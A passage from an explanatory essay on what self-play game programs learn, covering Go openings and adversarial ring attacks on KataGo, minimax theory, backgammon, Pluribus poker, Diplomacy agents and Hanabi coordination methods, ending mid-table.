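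The 3-3 invasion was extremely rare in the first third of Leela Zero's versions, then suddenly became common. The 12 most frequent patterns overall all relate to it. Leela Zero also fortified corners with a second stone, leaving either a one-space or a two-space gap between the stones. The one-space pattern spread very rapidly, declined, recovered, and then gradually gave way to the two-space pattern, which was also very popular with AlphaGo. Some other early favourites disappeared. Leela Zero and AlphaGo Zero both took up the 3-3 invasion fairly late and kept playing it in some form, which suggests that the invasion reflects something about Go and not just chance in one training run.

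However, the open programs are not fully independent. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, notes that Leela Zero at various points also trained on data from the stronger ELF OpenGo networks. Agreement between Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may therefore come partly from that data.

KataGo had human help with some openings. The Flying Dagger, a complicated joseki associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, contains unusual moves that a player must find to avoid falling behind. Wang and colleagues report that Wu manually added a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training, and that other programs still play some of them poorly. Self-play evidently does not find every good human sequence, particularly when the sequence depends on a single strange move.

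Earlier programs failed almost completely on a problem from a Japanese collection of 1713, but KataGo did better after more focused training. The trading firm Jane Street describes on its blog how it trained KataGo for a week, with about 70 per cent of games starting from positions in the problem. KataGo rediscovered the guzumi, one of the strangest moves that human analysts had found, only in the last few days. It also confirmed most of their other surprising tactics and proposed three new moves, which changed its assessment from a Black win by three points to a White win by one or two. Many of the starting positions came from human solutions, though nobody told the program which moves people thought best. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that attempts to analyse problems of this kind with AlphaZero-like programs have not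 produced definitive answers.

### How professionals responded

Professionals soon began to study with these programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. A move's score was 100 minus the number of percentage points by which its win rate fell below that of KataGo's preferred move. For example, if KataGo's preferred move had a 52 per cent win rate and the professional's had 49 per cent, the professional's move scored 97.

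The scores were almost flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made the sequence historically new. Before the strong programs arrived, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

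Professionals did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60 per cent also rose. Moves after the 20th improved too, though by then 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of computers' influence on experts, describes a natural experiment that supports the view that the software caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. One weakness of Shin and colleagues' measure is that it uses KataGo to rate moves, so professionals who come to favour the same kinds of moves as KataGo score higher even where KataGo is wrong.

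People disagree about how much human theory the programs overturned. After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Beheim, by contrast, sees signs that people and self-taught programs had converged. The mix of first and second moves changed abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and the main families of openings survived.

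Both can be right because they describe the game at different levels of detail. People had already found good places for the first stones, but they often misjudged what to do next. For example, professionals knew the 3-3 invasion sequence, but 361points ranks their failure to play it against a lone 4-4 stone as the biggest blind spot in human Go. Beheim's measure covers only the first few moves and would miss such a change. Habit might also help preserve the opening families, although professionals who study with these programs would have a strong incentive to drop a first move the programs rated as clearly bad.

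Some of the older openings were also developed under slightly different scoring rules. Black has an advantage from moving first, and compensating White with extra points became standard only in the early 1950s. Beheim notes that this allowed White to play less aggressively and forced Black to play less defensively. AlphaGo Zero's matches gave White 7.5 points, so if it plays differently from a nineteenth-century opening, that does not necessarily show that the opening was bad at the time.

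For a fair comparison we need human games from before 2016. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of 300 years of matches, in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the human's move more often in later games. Most of that trend predates the programs, so people must have been moving towards the same choices on their own. Agreement then rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. When a professional and KataGo now choose the same joseki, the professional may well have learned it from KataGo.

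### Losing to weak opponents

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo differently, by training an opponent specifically to beat it. This adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. With roughly 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to win more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

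The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically predicts victory with more than 99 per cent confidence, often until one move before it loses the whole group. More search reduces the problem, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. An expert player on the team learned the method from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. Other people have since used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs.

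*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training a new adversary against each defended program. The first was Wu's earlier addition of positions with rings to KataGo's training. For the second, the team trained a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a program around a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to see whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

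| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

These results are for programs running 65,536 simulations per move. KataGo is already superhuman with 64, while the transformer program reaches the level of top human players with 32,768. The first two defences worked well against the attacks the programs had trained on, but a ring of a different size or with different stones inside it could fool the programs again. Human players find all these variations about equally easy to handle.

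Amateurs can handle ring-shaped groups because they can trace the group and count its liberties. Wu hypothesizes that KataGo's network passes information around the ring without detecting when it has returned to its starting point, so the network counts the same liberties several times and evaluates the group as safe. On ordinary boards, where rings are rare, the faulty method and the correct one nearly always lead to the same move. Ladders may be a related case, since people read them by repeating a simple step until the ladder ends, while the network seems to learn ladders of different lengths separately.

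Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, but they have not ruled out that a different network design could fix the problem. If a program and its copy both wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither will attack it, and their games will never expose the mistake.

People have shared blind spots too. Professionals overlooked the early 3-3 invasion for generations, but they corrected that mistake within a few years of seeing the programs play, whereas KataGo kept losing rings of stones after more than a year of training on examples. Slightly altered pictures can similarly fool even very accurate image classifiers. So when a program and a professional choose the same joseki, that is good evidence that the joseki works, but much weaker evidence that they would agree about a position unlike any in the program's training.

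## Why do learners agree in two-player contests but not in games with more players?

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A program that learns such a game well enough can play well against any opponent without knowing what that opponent has learned. This is no longer true when there are more than two players, or when two players can both gain by cooperating. In the board game Diplomacy, self-taught programs learned to play in ways that fitted neither human play nor each other.

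### Why separately learned strategies fit together

AlphaZero networks trained from different seeds chose different replies to the Ruy Lopez, and learners can also make different choices in the small game below. Each player chooses plan A, plan B or a blunder. The table shows your payoff, and your opponent's is the same number with the sign reversed.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent blunders |
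|---|---|---|---|
| **You play A** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **You play B** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **You blunder** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

As long as both players stick to A or B, neither can gain by changing. All four combinations of A and B are therefore equilibria worth 0. If one training run settles on A and another on B, a match between their players is still one of these equilibria, so neither player is worse off.

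The same holds for every game of this type. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that a finite two-player zero-sum game has a single value v. You can guarantee yourself at least v on average, and your opponent can hold you to v:

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v,

where x is your strategy, y is your opponent's, and u is your average payoff. Either strategy may involve random choices.

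A short argument shows why players can combine strategies from different equilibria. Suppose (a, b) and (c, d) are both equilibria, with your strategy written first. Then

u(a, b) ≥ u(c, b) ≥ u(c, d).

The left-hand inequality holds because you gain nothing by switching from a to c while your opponent plays b. The right-hand one holds because your opponent gains nothing by switching from d to b while you play c, and in a zero-sum game a switch that doesn't help your opponent can't hurt you. Starting from the other equilibrium gives u(c, d) ≥ u(a, d) ≥ u(a, b), so all four payoffs must be equal. Playing c against b is also an equilibrium, because you can't get more than that payoff against b, and your opponent can't push you below it while you play c.

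An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game doesn't lose on average, as long as neither side has a built-in advantage or the players take turns playing each side (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019). In rock-paper-scissors, for example, you can't lose on average if you choose among the three options at random, with equal probability.

Under the theorem, all equilibrium strategies have the same value, but they can choose different moves. In the table, A and B do equally well against a competent opponent, although A gains more when the opponent blunders. Real programs also only approximate an equilibrium, so chance can decide which move they choose when the values differ slightly. And the guarantee doesn't cover a program just because it is very strong. KataGo beats every human at ordinary Go, but its heavy losses to the ring attack show that its strategy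 wasn't an equilibrium.

### Shared interests and third players

Now suppose you and an ally are invading a neighbour. You choose whether to attack its rich province or its poor one, and your ally chooses which attack to support. A supported attack earns each of you 2 in the rich province and 1 in the poor one, and an unsupported attack fails. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ally supports an attack on the rich province | Ally supports an attack on the poor province |
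|---|---|---|
| **You attack the rich province** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **You attack the poor province** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, since anyone who switches alone gets nothing. But one is worth twice as much as the other, so the game has no single value. You also can't combine strategies from different equilibria. If you have learned to attack the rich province and your ally has learned to support attacks on the poor one, you both get 0, even though each strategy works with the right partner.

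Making the payoffs add up to zero doesn't remove the need to coordinate once there is a third player. If the third player makes no choices and pays out whatever you and your ally win, the game is zero-sum, but you and your ally still have to match each other's choices. Brown and Sandholm use a dummy player like this to show that finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one in a two-player game that isn't zero-sum.

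They also give an example in which all the players are rivals, the Lemonade Stand Game. Each player picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from everyone else. Every equilibrium spaces the players evenly, but there are infinitely many ways to do that. Three players could stand at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, or at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. If each player works out a different one of these solutions and takes a place in it, they could end up at 12, 5 and 10. The players at 10 and 12 would then be two hours apart instead of four, and both would want to move.

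Self-play hides this problem, because copies of one program arrive at the same solution. The program's scores against itself can be excellent, but they don't measure how well it would play with unfamiliar players.

### Backgammon's opening moves

Backgammon is a two-player zero-sum game, so strong players should agree where one move is clearly best and may differ where several are almost equal. Players roll dice and race their checkers around a board of 24 points. If a checker stands alone on a point, an opponent who lands there sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on the same point are safe and block the opponent.

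*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing both sides. After every move, training shifted the network's forecast of the result toward its next forecast, and at the end of the game toward the actual result. One version received only the number of checkers on each point. After 200,000 games it played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as an earlier program that had trained on expert games. Like AlphaZero, it learned simple ideas first, such as hitting lone checkers, and subtler ones much later. The versions that challenged champions also used features that Tesauro had designed to capture expert concepts, so they relied more on human knowledge.

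TD-Gammon changed how experts open the game. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, they had nearly always used the 1 to "slot", moving a single checker to their own 5-point in the hope of making a block there next turn. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to the less risky "split", which moves one of the two rearmost checkers forward one step. Former world champion Bill Robertie published this analysis in 1992, and Tesauro reports that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments by 1995.

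The longer history is more complicated than a program correcting a human mistake. In *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, Robertie (2006) recounts that players had split with a 2-1 for at least 150 years before a bolder style made slotting fashionable in the 1960s and 1970s. Some top players doubted the programs' evaluations, because slotting leads to more "back games", a type of position that early programs played very badly. They were partly right, since the programs' estimates for slotting rose as they got better at back games. Later programs slot with a 2-1, split with a 4-1, and rate splitting only slightly higher with a 5-1.

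Opinion could swing like this because the two plays are worth almost the same. *Rollouts of Opening Moves* reports the results of the program GNU Backgammon playing out each leading option 46,656 times. *How to Play the Opening Rolls* (Keith, 2006) compares these results with a survey of what people played online between 1994 and 2004, covering about 2,500 openings for each roll. Most of the players were advanced or expert.

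| Opening roll | Most popular play | Next most popular play | Difference in value, in points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1 | 99.9% | at most 0.1% | more than 0.05 |
| 4-2 | 99.8% | at most 0.2% | more than 0.05 |
| 4-1 | 74.5% | 20.3% | 0.0087 |
| 2-1 | 60.1% | 35.6% | 0.0043 |
| 3-2 | 51.8% | 40.6% | 0.0001 |

With a 3-1 or a 4-2, one play is far better than the rest and nearly everyone makes it. With the other three rolls, the top two plays are less than a hundredth of a point apart and people split between them. But with a 4-3, the most popular play came out 0.0117 points worse than the next most popular, and with a 2-1, most people chose the slightly worse option. Also, some players had presumably learned their openings from programs.

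Robertie calls slotting with a 4-1 clearly wrong, but Keith notes that the gap has been shrinking as programs improve and may one day reverse. For the 2-1, estimates from a second program in eXtreme Gammon's *Opening in unlimited game (no Jacoby)* also put slotting ahead, by 0.0081 points. So better programs did settle some of these near-ties, but only after a decade of improvement and by margins that hardly affect who wins.

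Tesauro also thought that the dice helped TD-Gammon learn, because they forced it into varied positions. He warned that in a game without dice, a self-taught program might explore only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that still works when the program plays itself. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is a milder version of this problem.

### Six-player poker

The minimax theorem does not cover six-player poker, but self-play worked there anyway. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus plays no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players combine private cards with shared ones and can bet as much as they have. It learned its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play and using no human games. This took eight days on one server, and Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the computing power would have cost about $144.

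The method is called counterfactual regret minimisation. After simulating a hand, the program reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much more or less each alternative would have earned. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and then chooses actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies used during training converges to an equilibrium. This convergence is not guaranteed with six players. During real games, Pluribus also searches for improvements to its basic strategy.

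Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Over 10,000 hands, one copy of Pluribus playing against five professionals won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets. That is a very high rate against such opponents, although the standard error was 2.5. Two professionals then each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands from them, with a standard error of 1.5.

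Pluribus also provided an independent check on poker's folk wisdom. Professionals advise against "limping", which means entering a hand by merely matching the big blind instead of raising. Pluribus tried limping early in its training and gradually stopped, except when it had already put in half the big blind. But it makes "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. In a donk bet, a player who ended one round of betting by calling opens the next round with a bet. Most players avoid this because they regard it as weak, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked. Pluribus shows that a winning player can donk bet often, but evidence from one program can't show whether another run would do it as much.

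Self-play probably succeeded here without the guarantee because poker players have so little need to cooperate. The rules forbid collusion, and nobody's bet depends on another player making a matching one. Players also drop out as a hand goes on, often leaving only two to contest the pot. Six-player poker may therefore be close enough to a two-player contest for the usual methods to work, though nobody has proved this.

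### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a better test of what happens when players need each other. Seven players each control a European power on a map with 34 supply centres, and the first to capture 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Attacks on defended positions generally need support, so it is hard to get far without cooperating. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

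If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule gives player i a share of

Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ²,

where Cᵢ is the number of supply centres that player i holds. The shares always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum in the technical sense, and seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3 per cent.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without any human games. A player can often choose among more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders in a turn, far too many to examine. DORA uses one network to propose promising combinations and another to forecast how well each player will do. A search then looks for an equilibrium among the proposals by regret matching, a relative of the method behind Pluribus. It plays each action a with probability

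π(a) = max(0, R(a)) / Σ max(0, R(a′)),

where R(a) is the action's accumulated regret and the sum runs over all the candidate actions. DORA also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units and adds the best altered combination to the list if it is a clear improvement. The networks then train to match what the search found.

The same game also exists as a two-player contest between France and Austria, with the same map and rules. Bakhtin and colleagues invited five of its top players, including the one ranked first, to practise against DORA as much as they liked and then play official games. DORA won 87 per cent of the points over 26 games, or 78 per cent after an adjustment for luck. But it wasn't playing an equilibrium. The team trained an opponent specifically to beat DORA, and that opponent won 90.5 per cent of their games, much as happened with KataGo.

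Bakhtin and colleagues compared DORA with SearchBot in the seven-player game by putting one copy of one program at a table with six copies of the other. SearchBot is a good stand-in for a strong human. Gray, Lerer and colleagues built it by training a network to imitate 46,148 human games and adding a search (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020). Playing anonymously online against people, it had an average score of 26.6 per cent and ranked 17th of 901 players.

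| Lone player | Six other players | Lone player's score (par is 14.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another seed | 7.5% |
| DORA from another seed | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did badly when it played alone among SearchBots, and so did a lone SearchBot among DORAs. A difference in skill alone would not explain both results, because the better player should have scored above par even as the outsider. In poker, by contrast, Pluribus came out ahead whether it was alone among humans or in the majority.

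The games between two DORAs are stronger evidence, because they involved no human data. The two programs differed only in their random seed, yet each scored far below par among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs may converge to different equilibria. They explain that an order to support an attack works only if it exactly matches the attack, so a group can settle on any of several ways of dividing the work. A newcomer who expects a different division gives orders that fail.

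The scores alone don't prove that this happened. The programs may also have evaluated positions badly when the other players behaved in unfamiliar ways, as KataGo does with rings, which would lower an outsider's score even without rival conventions. DORA had no such trouble against unfamiliar human opponents in the two-player game, which supports the explanation based on conventions. But the seven-player DORA used a smaller network and a training procedure that needed less computation, so the two versions differ in more than the number of players.

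Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that started with networks trained on human games. One copy of this agent scored 36.3 per cent among six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 0.5 per cent among six copies of the agent. But the agent scored only 3.2 per cent among six DORAs, and one DORA scored 2.2 per cent among six copies of the agent. So a learner's starting point strongly influences which agents it can play well with.

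### Penalising departures from human play

A program that starts from human games can still drift away from human conventions. The agent that scored 36.3 per cent had stopped training early, after 50,000 updates. After 300,000 updates, its score among SearchBots had fallen to 28.4 per cent, although its training games still drew their candidate orders from a fixed model of human play. When the team let that model change during training too, the score after 300,000 updates was only 18.6 per cent. The agents seem to have become worse at playing with others as they adapted to copies of themselves.

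In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by penalising departures from human play throughout training. They argue that more computing power wouldn't solve the problem, because a complex game allows countless ways of cooperating and people use only a few of them. Their method, called DiL-piKL, has each player maximise

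u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ).

Here u(π) is the expected score from playing strategy π against the others, and τ is a model trained to imitate people. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)),

which is zero when the two strategies are identical and grows as the player favours actions that people seldom choose. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 the player cares only about the score, and with a very large λ it simply imitates people.

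Once the search has run for long enough, the resulting strategy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ),

where Q(a) is the average score that action a would have earned. This shows how the penalty settles near-ties. Suppose people choose option A nine times out of ten and option B once. If the two options earn the same, the player copies those proportions exactly. If B earns 0.05 more, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1, a player with λ = 0.01 chooses B about 94 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1 the figure is only about 15 per cent. A moderate penalty therefore preserves human habits where they cost little and overrides them where they cost a lot.

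DiL-piKL also varies λ. In training, each simulated player draws its λ at random, so the program trains with some players who closely imitate people and others who mostly pursue the score. When the finished agent, Diplodocus, chooses its own orders, it uses a λ of only 0.0001 after the first turn, but it still allows for other players who follow human habits more closely. Much of the human influence on its moves therefore comes from its predictions about the other players.

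The team tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each.

| Program | Average score (par is 14.3%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 26% | 4 points |
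| BRBot, trained against imitations of people | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength, among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA ranked 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. BRBot's score suggests that much of the advantage over DORA comes just from training with human-like players.

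Diplodocus learned about human conventions from records of human games rather than independently, so its success is no evidence that playing Diplomacy well requires those conventions. DORA, which had no such records, didn't find the conventions.

Three Diplomacy experts then reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. They disagreed about which version of Diplodocus was stronger, and one thought the version with the weaker penalty was very weak. But each picked a version of Diplodocus as the player they would most like to cooperate with. One expert wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do". It made sensible offers of support, but it didn't allow for people who would rather take revenge than make their best move. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia wouldn't attack.

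## What happens when partners must share a code?

When partners must share a code, separately trained learners tend to agree if the rules make one option different from the rest, and to disagree if the options differ only in name. DORA scored poorly among copies trained from another seed, which suggested this pattern, but Diplomacy is too complicated to show exactly where the programs' habits clashed. The cause is easier to see in smaller games where both partners always receive the same score.

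### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 otherwise. They can't talk and the levers have no labels, so the best they can do is choose at random, which scores 0.1 on average.

Now suppose one lever pays only 0.9. If both strangers avoid it and choose at random among the other nine, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11. If both choose the odd lever, they earn 0.9. More generally, if each of them chooses the odd lever with probability p, the average score is

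0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9,

which is highest at p = 1. The lever with the lowest payoff is the best choice because it is the only one that strangers can tell apart from the others.

A program trained by self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner, can instead settle on any of the nine better levers. The copy chooses the same lever, so the pair scores 1, and switching to the odd lever would lower their score by 0.1. A self-play learner could get stuck on the odd lever, since both choosing it is also an equilibrium, but a learner that finds its best possible score never ends up there. When Hu and colleagues trained self-play learners from 30 seeds, the learners scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate when paired with one another.

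### Relabelling the game

The nine better levers are interchangeable, and the general name for this is symmetry. A symmetry φ of a game is a way of relabelling its states, actions and observations that changes nothing else. In symbols, for all states s and s′ and every action a,

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a) and R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s),

where P is the probability of moving from one state to the next and R is the reward. What each player observes must also stay the same apart from the new labels. Shuffling the nine levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, and there are 362,880 ways to do it. Swapping one of them with the odd lever is not, because the payoffs would change.

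Let J(π¹, π²) be the average score when the partners use strategies π¹ and π². Self-play looks for the pair of strategies that maximises

J(π¹, π²).

Hu and colleagues propose a method called other-play, which maximises

E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where E_φ is the average over all the symmetries and φ(π²) is the partner's strategy with its labels changed. In practice, each partner sees the game through its own random relabelling during training. A strategy of always pulling one particular 1-point lever now earns only 1/9 on average, because the partner's version of it could point to any of the nine. The odd lever still earns 0.9, so other-play chooses it.

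People would often do better than this by using labels. If you and a friend get separated in New York, you might both think of the same famous meeting place, although nothing about the problem itself favours it. Such a place is called a focal point, and it depends on shared culture. Other-play is a method for partners without a shared culture. Hu and colleagues prove that, under that assumption, two designers can't do better by agreeing on another method.

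### Hanabi

Researchers usually test these methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which you see your partner's hand but not your own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the partners try to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. On your turn you can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. For a hint, you name a colour or a number and point out every card in your partner's hand that matches it. If either partner plays a card that doesn't fit, the pair loses one of three shared lives. Each correct card earns a point, so a perfect score is 25.

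Swapping the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game, but swapping the numbers does, because every stack has to start at 1. Hu and colleagues therefore used the 120 ways of rearranging the colours as their symmetries. They started from SAD, the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time, and trained 12 agents with each of four variants, using several network designs and random seeds. In some variants, the agents also had to predict which of their own cards were playable. The researchers then measured cross-play, which is how well agents from separate training runs play together.

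| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. In cross-play, the plain SAD agents fail almost completely because each has its own code. For instance, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

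Other-play rules out codes that depend on which colour a player names, but it still allows some arbitrary codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours leaves that rule unchanged, so other-play does not rule it out.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game of Hanabi with their best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players knew the game but weren't experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Agreement among seeds therefore does not guarantee agreement with people, and cross-play alone is not enough to tell whether machines find human conventions.

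The benefit of other-play also seems to depend on the details of training. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, added it to three self-play methods, and average cross-play scores fell for all three. With SAD, the average fell from 14.12 to 11.35. The standard errors were about a point, so no single drop is very certain. The same experiments still support the basic diagnosis. An agent's score with a new partner rose almost in proportion to how often that partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

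Agents that differ only in seed or network design still share most of their code, whereas real designers would write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by varying many technical settings of other-play, such as how the network starts out and how fast it learns. They paired the agents in Yokai, a newer cooperative game. Pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85, with no meaningful difference between them. This suggests that comparing seeds is a reasonable shortcut, although the test covers only one game and one method, and the researchers had discarded half of their 22 implementations for playing too poorly.

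### Taking hints literally

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it can't remove codes that those symmetries leave unchanged. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method intended to prevent arbitrary codes from forming at all. The learner interprets past actions as if the players had chosen them at random, but assumes that everyone will play well from now on. If a random partner tells you that a card is green, you learn only that it is green. If you and your partner had agreed to hint only playable cards, you would also infer that the card was safe to play.

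In a small example game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and a wall separates her from Bob. She can turn on a lamp that Bob can see or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also lose 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains 0.5.

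If Alice and Bob agreed beforehand on what the lamp meant, they could score 10 every time. Self-play agents do develop such a code, but "on" means cat in some training runs and dog in others, so agents from different runs score either 10 or −10 together. In off-belief learning, Bob treats the lamp as random. A guess would then score 0 on average, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5. Alice can predict this, so she expects 0.5 from using the lamp, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the wall. Every Alice that learns this way therefore removes the wall.

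The general rule is that the learner chooses action a with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(a) / T),

where Q(a) is the average score it expects after a, given those assumptions about the past and future, and T is a small number that controls how random its choices are. Hu and colleagues prove that this rule has exactly one solution. When two actions have the same value, the rule gives them equal probabilities, so chance never gets to pick a favourite. The proof only covers games in which players take turns. If two drivers choose a side of the road at the same moment, there are no past actions to interpret, and off-belief learning could settle on either side just as self-play could.

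The method can also be applied repeatedly to produce higher levels of player. A level 2 player interprets past actions as if a level 1 player had taken them, a level 3 player interprets them as if a level 2 player had, and so on. A level 1 player gives useful hints and rarely passes up a good move, so a level 2 player can infer more from its partner's actions. The table includes scores for games played with a program trained to imitate human play, which is a rough stand-in for a human partner.

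| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 out of 25 points without relying on any conventions. Further levels add about three points in self-play, and agents from separate runs can still coordinate with each other. Like other-play agents, these agents were trained without human data, but they play better with an agent that imitates people.

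However, the runs agree partly because they share a method. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes two other agents with conflicting habits. Suppose the red stack has reached 2 and your partner holds the red 3. To signal that your partner should play it, Rank Bot, which learned through other-play, would hint "3", while Color Bot would hint "red". Color Bot learned its habit because the researchers rewarded colour hints early in training. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the level 4 agents averaged 21.78 with Color Bot but only 14.46 with Rank Bot.

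Colours and numbers have different roles in the game, so the choice between hinting one or the other is not symmetric. The two options still seem almost equally good, since other-play and off-belief agents both score about 24.1 with their own kind. Off-belief learners make the same choice each time because they all start by imagining the same random partner. If two designers picked different methods, their agents would not be guaranteed to make the same choice.

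### The convention gap

A cross-play score shows that two agents have incompatible habits, but not what the habits are. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) proposes a more direct measure. For each card played in Hanabi, it calculates the chance that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate.

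For example, suppose hints have shown that your card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. After you rule out the cards you can see elsewhere, eight possible cards remain, including one red 2 and two blue 4s, so playing yours has a 5/8 chance of failing. If players in such positions fail much less often than that, they probably have another source of information.

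Fukushima and colleagues prove that over many games the gap must be zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what was said and seen, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards also produces one. Conventions can also exist when the gap is zero, since a player who plays only cards that are certain to be playable has a gap of zero whatever the partner does.

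Fukushima and Puphal use this measure to compare people with off-belief agents, including a fifth level.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
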